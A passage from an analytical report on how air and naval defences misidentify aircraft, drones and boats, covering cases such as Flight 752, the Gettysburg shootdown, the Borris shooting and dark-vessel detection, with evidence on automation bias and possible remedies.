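The panel thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It also criticised Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises, yet no one had properly fixed it. In a third incident, an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

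An airliner is in some ways more exposed than the Tornado was. It cannot give a Mode 4 reply even when all its equipment is working, and it may fly straight towards a battery defending the airport as it descends to land. Its civil transponder reply could show that it is not a missile, but only if the computer or crew uses that reply. Ordinary airspace also has far more than 4,000 civil flights for each attack, so an error rate that is tiny in a test could still put many airliners at risk.

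### Flight 752: a launcher with the wrong north

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Iran had launched ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. For three days, Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the airliner.

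Iran's civil aviation authority later traced the disaster to the crew's failure to realign the launcher after moving it. A mobile launcher's radar measures direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to give a compass bearing. In the Iranian account, the missed realignment caused an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was to the south-east, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the screen showed it to the west-south-west, at 250 degrees, so it did not seem to be coming from the airport.

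The operator reported the target, but his message never reached the coordination centre. He fired less than half a minute later without permission, which the procedures forbade.

If this account is right, the radar detected a real aircraft and measured its distance correctly. A better classifier would not have fixed the bearing, and might have given the wrong label a higher confidence score if it had learned to treat that direction as dangerous. But the same error would have shifted the bearing of every other aircraft on the screen by 107 degrees, so comparing one known airliner with its true position could have revealed the error. The misalignment also could not change the aircraft's height, and Flight 752 was climbing through about 8,000 feet, which would be unusual for a low-flying cruise missile.

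A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence that Iranian officials had ordered or planned the shootdown. But it considered Iran's account incomplete and poorly supported, because Iran concentrated on the launcher's crew and said little about the senior officials who had kept the airspace open. Ukraine's government also accused Iran of hiding the true causes. An Ontario judge had already ruled in May 2021 that the attack was more likely than not intentional, but Iran did not defend the case, so nobody challenged the claimants' evidence in court. The misalignment is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from Iran, which had an obvious interest in blaming a junior crew.

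### The *Gettysburg*'s missing friends

The *Gettysburg*'s crew had the opposite problem in December 2024, when the ship's systems failed to mark friendly jets as friendly. Crew members who believed the equipment was working could take a missing friendly symbol as evidence that a jet was not friendly, which is an error of omission. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology.

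The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over the operations room while the jets were returning. Some of the new shift did not know about the IFF faults. The investigators still found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

Other problems left the crew with fewer ways to notice that IFF was wrong. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times. The War Zone reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the firing, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar.

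The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. A member of the group's staff told investigators that the group had never held a joint exercise longer than two days, and had worked through a list of tasks without time to repeat the ones that went badly. The cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

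The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the officer in charge of the group's battle watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The captain had decided to fire, so putting a person in charge of firing did not prevent the mistake.

Much less is known about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, though both governments attribute the loss to Kuwaiti forces. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as friendly-fire losses. Reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot them down came from unnamed sources, and officials had not confirmed them when Ryan summarised them in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident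 in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) favoured the explanation that a Patriot shot them down, but stated that the cause was unknown. The case is therefore not evidence for or against automation.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Accidents cannot show how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, because nobody investigates the cases where they reject it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults to see how often they accept such advice. There were 1,000 participants from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

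Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its opinion was right.

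Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The rate depended partly on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn used a model to estimate that, with an AI adviser, people with the least AI background switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time when advised by an AI, compared with about 18% for those who got every round right.

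These rates measure how much people rely on advice, including when they sensibly switch to a correct answer, so they can't be read as rates of mistaken reliance. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser who claims to have been tested.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

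| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. It is the more useful comparison for a commander because it covers only trials where the AI gave wrong advice.

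The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful. The paper says it counts only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in about 45% of them, would produce roughly 1,580 trials in total. The paper reports 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, and someone who keeps a correct answer after the AI has endorsed it has not rejected anything. (Its historical example is doubtful too: in 1988, Aegis recorded Flight 655's data correctly, but did not label it an airliner.)

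The cadets' better results are encouraging, but military training may not have caused them. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, when AI tools were less common. The cadets were also students looking at pictures, so their results may not apply to a tired crew that thinks a missile is coming. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as the one on the *Gettysburg*, because participants had no chance to notice a missing alert.

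### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing operators how reliable a label is can change what they do. In the nine-country study, describing an AI as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. Cadets switched almost twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one. The result shows that people respond to a claim of reliability, but not that displaying one improves their decisions, because the tested adviser in the experiment was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues take the response as a sign of well-judged trust, and outside the experiment a tested system usually does deserve more trust. A confidence score would also have been of little use to the launcher crew in Tehran, because a computer that has not detected its own misalignment cannot lower its score to reflect it.

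Requiring an independent clue deals with that problem more directly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question and verify a machine's output. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The review supports requiring an independent clue, but it was not a trial of air defence crews.

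The clue must also be independent of the label, so that one fault cannot make both wrong. A second IFF query was a poor check on the Tornado because it relied on the same broken transponder. A track from another radar that had followed the jet out of Iraq would have been a good check. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would catch a broken transponder before a missile crew had to interpret the lack of a reply.

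Slower modes of fire have less experimental support. In the nine-country study, participants switched on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds could combine less time with a more hidden aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. The best evidence for waiting is the British board's judgement, about a single case, that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over major actions. One compromise would be to keep automatic fire for ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond, and require approval for everything else. That might have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because the false track in that case appeared as a ballistic missile.

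Armed forces most often promise better training as the remedy. In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003). The Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Neither service has published a comparison of crews' errors before and after changes in training.

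A useful test would give crews realistic tracks, make the system wrong on a few of them without warning, and count both the airliners they shot down and the attackers they missed. The faults would have to be rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that expects a fault in every exercise will check every label, but may stop checking after a month at sea in which the machine has always been right.

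## Why drone defences fire on ordinary aircraft

A counter-drone system combines sensors and weapons to detect, classify and stop small drones. Its operators search the airspace used by birds, balloons and light aircraft for objects that older air defence radars were built to ignore. Since late 2024, soldiers and missile crews watching for drones have fired, or reportedly fired, on several civil aircraft.

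### Why small drones are hard to classify

Small drones return weak radar echoes. If a quadcopter reflects a thousandth as much energy as an airliner, a radar will detect it at less than a fifth of the range, because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. Drones are also slow, and air defence radars commonly filter out slow echoes, most of which come from trees, waves, vehicles and birds. An operator who relaxes the filter to detect drones will also detect more birds.

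Larger drones can resemble light aircraft in speed and shape. The Shahed, an attack drone that Iran designed and Russia uses, flies at about 100 knots, close to the speed of a small private plane. Ukraine has converted light aircraft into long-range attack drones, so even a clear view of an aircraft's shape may not be enough to tell whether it is a drone.

Most drones carry no aviation transponder, but neither do birds, balloons or some light aircraft. The United States and the European Union require many drones to broadcast an identity by radio, but an attacker can switch the broadcast off. Zeng and colleagues propose an "electronic licence plate", a tag that adds an identity to the radio signal it reflects. The tag could confirm that a drone is authorised but, like IFF, could not prove that an untagged object is hostile.

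On 6 September 2026, Polish radar detected an object apparently crossing from Belarus. The air force cleared civil traffic from a strip of airspace and sent an Mi-24 helicopter, which can fly slowly enough to inspect a small object. MiGFlug's *Poland Scrambled an Mi-24 Over Belarus. It Was Birds* (2026) reports that the military took 92 minutes to announce that the object was a large flock of birds. The military had seen no Russian bomber activity in the preceding hours, so it had little reason to hurry. A drone flying at 100 knots would cover about 150 nautical miles in 92 minutes.

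### Rotors, radio, sound and cameras

Radar can distinguish many drones from birds by their rotors. A 12-centimetre blade turning 100 times a second has a tip speed of about 75 metres a second. On a 10-gigahertz radar, the tips shift the frequency of the echo by up to 5,000 hertz, while the body of a drone flying at 10 metres a second shifts it by about 670. A bird's wings move much more slowly and spread the echo far less. But the blades are small and often plastic, so their echo is the first to fade with distance. Light aircraft and turboprop airliners have propellers too, so the radar must also measure how fast the blades turn. Balloons have no moving parts, so the best test for one is probably whether it drifts with the wind.

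Radio receivers can detect the signals between a drone and its pilot and compare them with a library of known models. A good match is strong evidence of a drone, though the drone may belong to a photographer or the police. The absence of a signal does not rule out a drone, because some drones follow a programmed route and others receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable.

Microphones work only at short range and poorly in wind. A two-bladed drone rotor turning 100 times a second hums at 200 hertz, while the six-bladed propellers of a Dash 8-400 airliner hum at about 85 hertz in cruise. A computer can easily separate those pitches in a quiet recording, but a nervous listener may notice only that the aircraft has propellers. Sound from 2,700 metres away also takes about eight seconds to arrive, during which an airliner flying at 250 knots moves a kilometre.

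Cameras show an object's shape in daylight, but at night they may show only its lights. A single camera, like the human eye, does not measure distance, and without the distance nobody can work out the object's size or speed.

Most published accuracy figures for these methods come from recordings of known objects or from simulations. Error rates in service are much harder to measure, because somebody has to establish afterwards what each contact was. Forsvarskommandoen, the headquarters of Denmark's armed forces, acknowledged in *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026) that the forces had no rigorous system for this when reports of drones multiplied in September 2025.

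### Borris: 43 shots as an airliner passed

On the evening of 28 September 2025, soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at Borris, a camp and firing range in western Denmark, fired 43 rifle shots at what they believed was a drone. A Dash 8-400 operated by the Norwegian airline Widerøe was flying past on its way to Billund.

In the original account, which Forsvarskommandoen repeated in June 2026, someone noticed a flying object at about 20:05, checked a flight-tracking service and found an airliner at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw an object at a height of 150 to 200 metres. Experienced marksmen watched it for about five minutes under a clear sky and fired at about 20:20, on the duty officer's orders. By then no relevant aircraft was overhead.

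The Danish broadcaster TV 2 found evidence against that timeline. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes a local resident's message, sent at 20:09, that soldiers had just shot at a plane over the camp. According to flight data, the airliner was over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07.

On 1 October 2026, the army's chief, Major General Peter Boysen, changed the official time of the shooting to between 20:06 and 20:08. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports that the army based the new time on a soldier's video and the record of a phone call made at 20:07:57, apparently after the shots. Army headquarters had settled on the same two minutes before its first report in November 2025, but published 20:20 instead. The army does not explain why in its revised report. In a written statement quoted by Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas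 danesas admiten fallos en un informe sobre incursiones*, the military conceded only that an overlap between the shooting and the airliner's passage "cannot be ruled out". But Boysen told reporters that the soldiers had fired as the airliner passed, according to Grimnes (2026) in *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer*.

The army still believes that the soldiers probably shot at drones. The soldiers say they are certain they did, and that they fired in a completely different direction from the airliner. The army also argues that their ammunition could reach a height of only about 1,900 metres, while the airliner was at 2,100 metres, according to the revised account, and never came closer to the soldiers than about 2,700 metres. This is good evidence that the soldiers could not have hit the airliner, but it does not rule out that someone aimed at it.

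Someone could mistake the airliner for a drone by misjudging its distance. Its wings span 28.4 metres, so from 2,700 metres away they look about as wide as a 1.8-metre object at 175 metres. If the airliner was flying at 250 knots, it would also have appeared to cross the sky as fast as an object at 175 metres moving at about 8 metres a second. Anyone who assumed the lights were 175 metres away would therefore have seen what looked like a large drone flying at a normal speed. Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves* reports that the Danish broadcaster DR found the airliner's lights and propeller noise consistent with the soldiers' descriptions.

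Witnesses said the object filled most or all of the rifle sight, but the airliner would have filled only about a tenth of the six or seven degrees of sky that a fourfold sight typically shows. If the witnesses remembered this correctly, they saw something much closer.

The revised time still weakens the army's case, because a separate drone would have had to appear in the same few minutes as an airliner that matches much of the description. If the 20:05 sighting is correctly timed, there was also too little time for anyone to have watched a second object for five minutes. The object now seems at least as likely to have been an airliner as a drone, although nobody has proved either.

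### Beit El: a drone report and a low approach

The evidence of a mistake is clearer at Beit El, an Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank. Arnaout and Demir (2026), citing Israeli media, report that the Israeli military acknowledged firing on a civilian aircraft on 28 May 2026 after a unit mistook it for a drone. The aircraft was heading to Ben Gurion Airport. Nobody reported damage or injuries, and the military did not specify what it had fired.

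Residents had reported several unidentified drones, and the military sent troops to search. Controllers had shifted approach routes eastwards, so airliners were passing over the area unusually low, and the soldiers saw one where they were not used to seeing any. The military was also examining whether a police drone had prompted the first reports. If it had, the residents may have been wrong only about whose drone it was.

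### Three Russian cases, one with an official admission

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was trying to land at Grozny in southern Russia during a Ukrainian drone attack when explosions damaged it. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He said the air defences had been responding to Ukrainian drones, and mentioned technical faults in the Russian system.

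Putin's statement settles whose missiles they were, but not whether the crew took the airliner for a drone. The crew might have fired at a real drone and endangered the airliner by accident. In *Russian Air Defenses Reportedly Mistake Civilian Aeroflot Jet for Drone*, Litnarovych mentions files leaked anonymously to Azerbaijani journalists that appear to confirm a direct order to destroy the aircraft. Even if the files are genuine, such an order would not by itself show what the commander thought the aircraft was.

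That article is mainly about a much weaker claim, by the Russian journalist Alexander Nevzorov, that a Pantsir-S missile system fired on Aeroflot flight 1845 as it approached Moscow on 11 July 2025, causing minor damage. He cited unnamed sources and shared a recording in which a man repeatedly warns that the aircraft is a passenger flight. Tracking data show a normal landing, though a near miss might not have disturbed the flight path. If the recording is authentic, someone identified the airliner correctly but could not get the missile crew to act on the warning, which would be a failure of communication more than of classification.

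The evidence is even weaker for the Kolomna case, south-east of Moscow. *Near Moscow, air defense shot down a light-engine aircraft*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, repeats a claim by unnamed Russian media that air defences mistook a light aircraft for a Ukrainian drone in March 2026 and shot it down, killing both people on board. The claim is plausible because some Ukrainian drones are converted light aircraft, but this second-hand report is weak evidence for it.

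### El Paso: a weapon in shared airspace

In February 2026, officials in El Paso, Texas, fired a directed-energy weapon, which uses a beam instead of a projectile, at a suspected Mexican drug cartel drone. The Pentagon had lent the weapon for use near the border. The target was a party balloon, according to unnamed sources in press reports summarized by the Washington Examiner's *Finger-pointing, feuding, and frustration over El Paso airspace fiasco*. Party balloons often have a metal coating that reflects radar well.

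The Border Patrol was supposed to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civil airspace, at a meeting planned for later that month. When the FAA learned that someone had already used the weapon where airliners fly, it ordered the airspace closed for ten days, until the date of the meeting, but reopened it within hours. By then medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, New Mexico, and hundreds of travellers were stranded.

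The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, insisted that the authorities had dealt with a real cartel drone. Members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation. Some reports suggested that the closure resulted more from a dispute between the Pentagon and the FAA over testing anti-drone weapons near civil aircraft.

The closure made sense even if the target was a drone. A beam that misses its target, or burns through a balloon, continues into the sky beyond, and the FAA could not judge the danger to aircraft without knowing where and when operators would fire. The agencies could have agreed beforehand on firing directions and a direct line to air traffic control. Without an agreement, the FAA's only precaution was to keep every aircraft away, which harmed patients and passengers regardless of what the object turned out to be.

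### The cases compared

| Object | Believed identity | Sensor or observer | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 8243, an airliner | Unclear; possibly a drone | Missile crew; what they saw is unknown | 38 deaths | Strong that Russian missiles caused the damage, weak on why |
| Aeroflot flight 1845 | Drone, reportedly | Crew of a Pantsir-S, reportedly | Safe landing; minor damage claimed | Weak: unnamed sources and an unverified recording |
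| Borris: an airliner or a real drone | Drone | Soldiers, by eye and through rifle sights | 43 shots; airliner unharmed | Strong on the timing, disputed on the target |
| Kolomna: a light aircraft | Ukrainian drone, reportedly | Unknown | Two deaths reported | Weak: unnamed media, relayed |
| Beit El: a civilian aircraft | Drone | Troops sent to search | No reported damage | Fairly strong: acknowledged, according to Israeli media |
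| El Paso: a party balloon, reportedly | Cartel drone | Unknown | Airspace closed for hours | Strong on the closure, disputed on the object |
| Eastern Poland: a flock of birds | Unidentified intruder | Radar, followed by checks | Nobody fired | Strong: the Polish command's own finding |

None of these accounts describes an automated classifier choosing the wrong label. At Borris, the soldiers judged by eye without a classifier, and the only electronic aid mentioned, the flight-tracking service, correctly showed an airliner. The published account of Beit El mentions only a unit's misidentification. Missile systems such as the Pantsir can automate parts of an engagement, but the reports on the Russian cases do not say whether a computer or a person made the identification.

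Better classification software would therefore have done little for the soldiers at Borris, who mainly needed to know how far away the lights were. With a laser rangefinder, they could have measured at once whether the distance was 175 or 2,700 metres. Two sentries could also have worked it out by comparing viewing angles over the radio. If an object is 175 metres directly above one sentry, another standing 500 metres away sees it 19 degrees above the horizon. If it is 2,700 metres up, the second sentry sees it at about 80 degrees, almost overhead. Forsvarskommandoen now lists measuring the distance to an object among the abilities its forces need.

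### How alerts and public reports produce more reports

The soldiers at Borris had been expecting drones for days. Grimnes reports that one supposedly hovered 30 metres above the camp on the night before 24 September, shining a light on a building. The next night, soldiers fired nine shots at several more drones and missed. On 27 September, Defence Command Denmark confirmed in *Regarding drones over Denmark* that drones had been sighted at several military sites the previous night.

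If an alert like this is well founded, an ambiguous light is more likely to be a drone than it would otherwise be. The Danish alert had begun on 22 September, when reports of drones closed Copenhagen Airport for four hours. The police spoke of a "capable" actor, and the prime minister called the incidents the most serious hybrid attack yet on Denmark's critical infrastructure.

Nine months later, Danish police could neither confirm nor rule out drones at Copenhagen Airport. EFE's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026) reports that police districts elsewhere had confirmed no drones in more than 7,000 reported incidents. The lead investigator, quoted in Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026), said the police were left with witness statements and isolated radar echoes that they could not explain. Reuters' *Danish police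 find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* reports that the armed forces, however, believe drones did fly over military installations several times, based on soldiers' observations and technical information.

Officials had good reason to take the first reports seriously, because at least nineteen Russian drones had entered Poland less than two weeks before the airport closed. But public warnings increase the number of people watching the sky. If 1,000 observers each mistake something for a drone once in 50 nights, they will send in an average of 20 false reports a night. If a warning doubles the number of observers, they will send in 40, and officials may take the increase as a sign that the attack is growing.

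Something similar may have happened in Denmark, where the Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) received nearly 200 drone reports from military units in two weeks. The number rose as it posted extra soldiers to watch. It did not know how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it had nothing to compare the reports with. Some observers may have seen a glider. The defence minister's notes for a parliamentary hearing, Folketinget's *Talepapir* (2025), mention small planes and light from wind-turbine blades as things people mistake for drones.

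The reporting format made this worse, because units sent every such report under the heading "drone incident", even when nobody had checked what the object was. A staff officer counting reports by heading would have counted these unchecked sightings as drones. The armed forces changed the heading to "report of air observation" on 29 September, the day after the shooting at Borris.

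## How ships and boats are misidentified

Ships are slow, so a naval crew usually has more time to identify a ship than an aircraft. A cargo ship at 15 knots takes four hours to cover 60 nautical miles, which an airliner covers in under nine minutes. Crews have much less time to identify small boats. Many carry no transponder, radar may not detect them until they are close, and a fast one that turns towards a warship from a mile away can reach it in about two minutes.

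### What identifies a vessel

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by AIS, the maritime counterpart of ADS-B. A ship under way transmits every few seconds on VHF radio. Nearby ships and shore stations receive the signals, and satellites pick them up farther out. The position normally comes from GPS, while the crew or an installer enters the ship's name and type. Receivers have no built-in way to check any of this information.

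A warship's radar also detects vessels that do not broadcast, but only as far as the horizon. An antenna 20 metres above the water can detect a boat two metres high up to about 13 nautical miles away, but in rough seas the echoes from waves may hide a small wooden boat until it is much closer. Satellites can search a far larger area. Some carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along the satellite's path into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. But each image shows only one moment, and the next one of the same area may be taken days later.

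At close range, a camera may show a name or hull number, and an officer can call the vessel on VHF channel 16, the international distress and calling channel. The officer can then look up the flag and owner in a registry. The best search term is the IMO number, a seven-digit number that stays with a hull through every change of name, flag and owner, but many small fishing boats don't have one.

### Matching broadcasts to detections

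Suppose a satellite takes a radar image at noon, and a ship sent AIS reports at 11:50 and 12:10. Matching software can assume that the ship moved steadily between the two reports and was halfway between the two reported positions at noon. The software then looks in the image for a vessel of about the right length near that point. It does the same for every other ship that was broadcasting, and flags the leftover detections, which people often call "dark vessels".

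The estimated position is wrong if the ship turned between reports. SAR images also show moving ships in the wrong place, because SAR calculates position partly from the Doppler shift of the echo, which the ship's own movement changes. A ship at 12 knots can appear several hundred metres from its true position. If a silent vessel is nearby, the software may give it the broadcasting ship's name and flag the broadcasting ship as dark. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) cautions against calling an unmatched detection a dark vessel without documenting the matching rules.

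Even good software wrongly flags many vessels as "dark". If 900 of 1,000 vessels are broadcasting and the software matches 95% of those to their broadcasts, it flags the other 45 along with the 100 silent vessels, so nearly a third of the flagged vessels are actually broadcasting.

The software must also work out whether a silent vessel should have been broadcasting. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that make international voyages (500 for cargo ships that do not). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes software that estimates a vessel's class and tonnage from the image, decides whether its transponder should be on, and only then looks for a match. Volume is hard to judge from above, and the researchers had no large public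 collection of SAR images labelled with tonnage. They also define dark vessels as those whose crews switch off the transponder on purpose, but an image cannot show whether the crew did so.

Other software follows a vessel from one image to the next without AIS, by comparing sizes and positions. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports a test aboard the satellite CogniSAT-6. Off Dakar, the software found eight of the ten matches verified with AIS, and re-identified one vessel in a second image that was not transmitting AIS. With only ten cases, the true success rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The test left out vessels shorter than 60 metres, which include most fishing boats.

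### Why silence is weak evidence

*Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) lists reasons for a missing signal: the rules may not require AIS, the crew may have forgotten to switch it on, or they may want to go unnoticed, for legitimate or illegitimate reasons. International guidelines let a captain switch AIS off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example when pirates could use the signal to find it.

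Researchers led by a non-profit group used machine learning to search two petabytes of satellite images for vessels, as Global Fishing Watch describes in *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space*. They published the worldwide results in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. The Baltic paper uses the same survey, so its figures do not independently confirm those results.

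| Vessels, 2017–2021 | Share missing from public tracking |
|---|---|
| Industrial fishing vessels, worldwide | 72–76% |
| Transport and energy vessel activity, worldwide | 21–30% |
| All vessels, Baltic study area | 21% |
| All vessels, Skagerrak strait | 13% |

These figures do not measure wrongdoing. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* (2024) notes that the law does not require every boat to broadcast its position. Some fishing boats also report to their own government through a separate vessel monitoring system. If no smugglers broadcast and 75% of fishing vessels don't either, the lack of a broadcast multiplies the odds that a vessel is smuggling by only 1.33.

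A ship that broadcasts its position can still appear in the wrong place, because AIS depends on the same satellite signals that jamming and spoofing disrupt for aircraft. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the shipping analysis firm Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. People can also fake AIS messages. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both moored in Odesa. A defender who relied on AIS would have seen what looked like a provocative approach by two NATO warships.

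### A fishing boat that seemed to attack

On 16 July 2012, a security team on the USNS *Rappahannock*, an American refuelling ship, fired a heavy machine gun at a 15-metre fishing boat about ten miles off Dubai's port of Jebel Ali, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The team had misjudged what the boat was about to do. Knowing that it was a fishing boat would not have ruled out an attack, since an attacker can fill a fishing boat with explosives.

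U.S. Navy investigators found that the boat had approached at more than 28 knots, on what looked like a collision course, and had come within 23 metres. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013), the gunner opened fire moments before the order to fire, but the investigators accepted this as self-defence. Dubai's police chief said the boat had been on its proper course and posed no danger. The Navy investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates.

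Both sides could be describing the same course. From 1,000 metres away, a boat that will pass 100 metres in front of a ship is less than six degrees off a course that will hit it. The sailors also had reason to fear small boats, because suicide bombers in one had killed 17 sailors on the USS *Cole* in 2000. But that boat had come alongside without alarming the crew, who mistook it for a harbour service boat. An attack therefore doesn't require speed, and speed is not good evidence of one.

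### Warning a boat that has no radio

A call on channel 16 is useless if the boat has no radio or nobody is listening. The ship's crew must then use signals the boat's crew can see or hear, such as a horn, loudspeaker, flares, a bright light, a laser or shots into the water. The table shows how long a boat takes to reach the ship.

| Closing speed | From 2,000 metres | From 1,000 metres | From 500 metres |
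|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 6 min 29 s | 3 min 14 s | 1 min 37 s |
| 28 knots | 2 min 19 s | 1 min 9 s | 35 s |
| 40 knots | 1 min 37 s | 49 s | 24 s |

The usable time is shorter, because the ship's crew must stop a boat carrying explosives before it gets close enough to do damage. If they need to stop it 200 metres away and first notice it at 1,000 metres, travelling at 28 knots, they have 56 seconds. In that time they must decide it is a danger and warn it, and the people on the boat must notice the warning, understand it and turn.

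The Navy's initial statement, published by CENTCOM as *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012), described repeated attempts to warn the boat. Investigators later identified two kinds of warning, a laser and machine-gun shots, and said there had been no time for others. The National reports that the fishermen insisted there had been no warning. Both sides may be telling the truth, because in daylight, a crew on a fast boat with a loud engine could easily miss a laser or splashes in the water.

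This also affects what a crew can infer when a boat keeps coming. If attackers always ignore a warning and half of innocent crews miss it, the odds that a boat is attacking only double when it ignores the warning. If just one innocent crew in 20 misses the warning, the odds rise 20-fold. A clearer warning therefore protects fishermen and gives the gunner better evidence.

After the shooting, the authorities distributed flyers in Arabic, Urdu, Tamil, Hindi and Malayalam telling boat crews to keep away from naval vessels and heed lasers, flares and warning shots. A ten-second warning would take 50 seconds to shout in all five languages, so it makes sense to explain the signals beforehand. The Navy also expanded its escorts for ships heading into port. An escort can meet an approaching boat farther from the ship, which leaves more time to warn it.

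### A captured trawler taken for a pirate ship

On 18 November 2008, the Indian frigate INS *Tabar* sank a ship in the Gulf of Aden that the navy called a pirate "mother ship", meaning a larger vessel from which pirates launch speedboats. The navy said that the ship had refused to stop and that armed men were visible on board (*India's navy sinks pirate ship*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008). It was actually a Thai trawler, the *Ekawat Nava 5*, which pirates had seized earlier that day. At least 14 of the trawler's fishermen died or went missing.

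The vessel did carry armed men, and the navy said it fired only after they did. But the navy mistook the type of vessel, and so was wrong about who else was on board. Pirates off Somalia often used captured fishing vessels as mother ships, with the original crews still aboard, so even a correct identification of a pirate mother ship should have raised the possibility of hostages.

The trawler's owner, Sirichai-Ekawat, said his company had reported the hijacking to the International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that collects piracy reports, which sent the trawler's identity, photograph and position to navies in the area. He said the trawler was sunk ten hours after it was hijacked. He also accused the Indians of knowingly firing on hostages, but his evidence is weak. *Pirate 'mother ship' sunk by India was Thai trawler* (Buncombe, 2008) reports that the Indian Navy had no direct link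 to the bureau and that it was unclear what the frigate's crew had been told.

### Ships linked to the wrong country

From late 2023, Yemen's Houthi forces attacked merchant ships in and near the Red Sea that they associated with Israel and, later, the United States and Britain. A ship may fly one country's flag, belong to a company in a second and have a manager in a third. Its appearance doesn't reveal all these links, so anyone choosing targets by country depends on ownership records.

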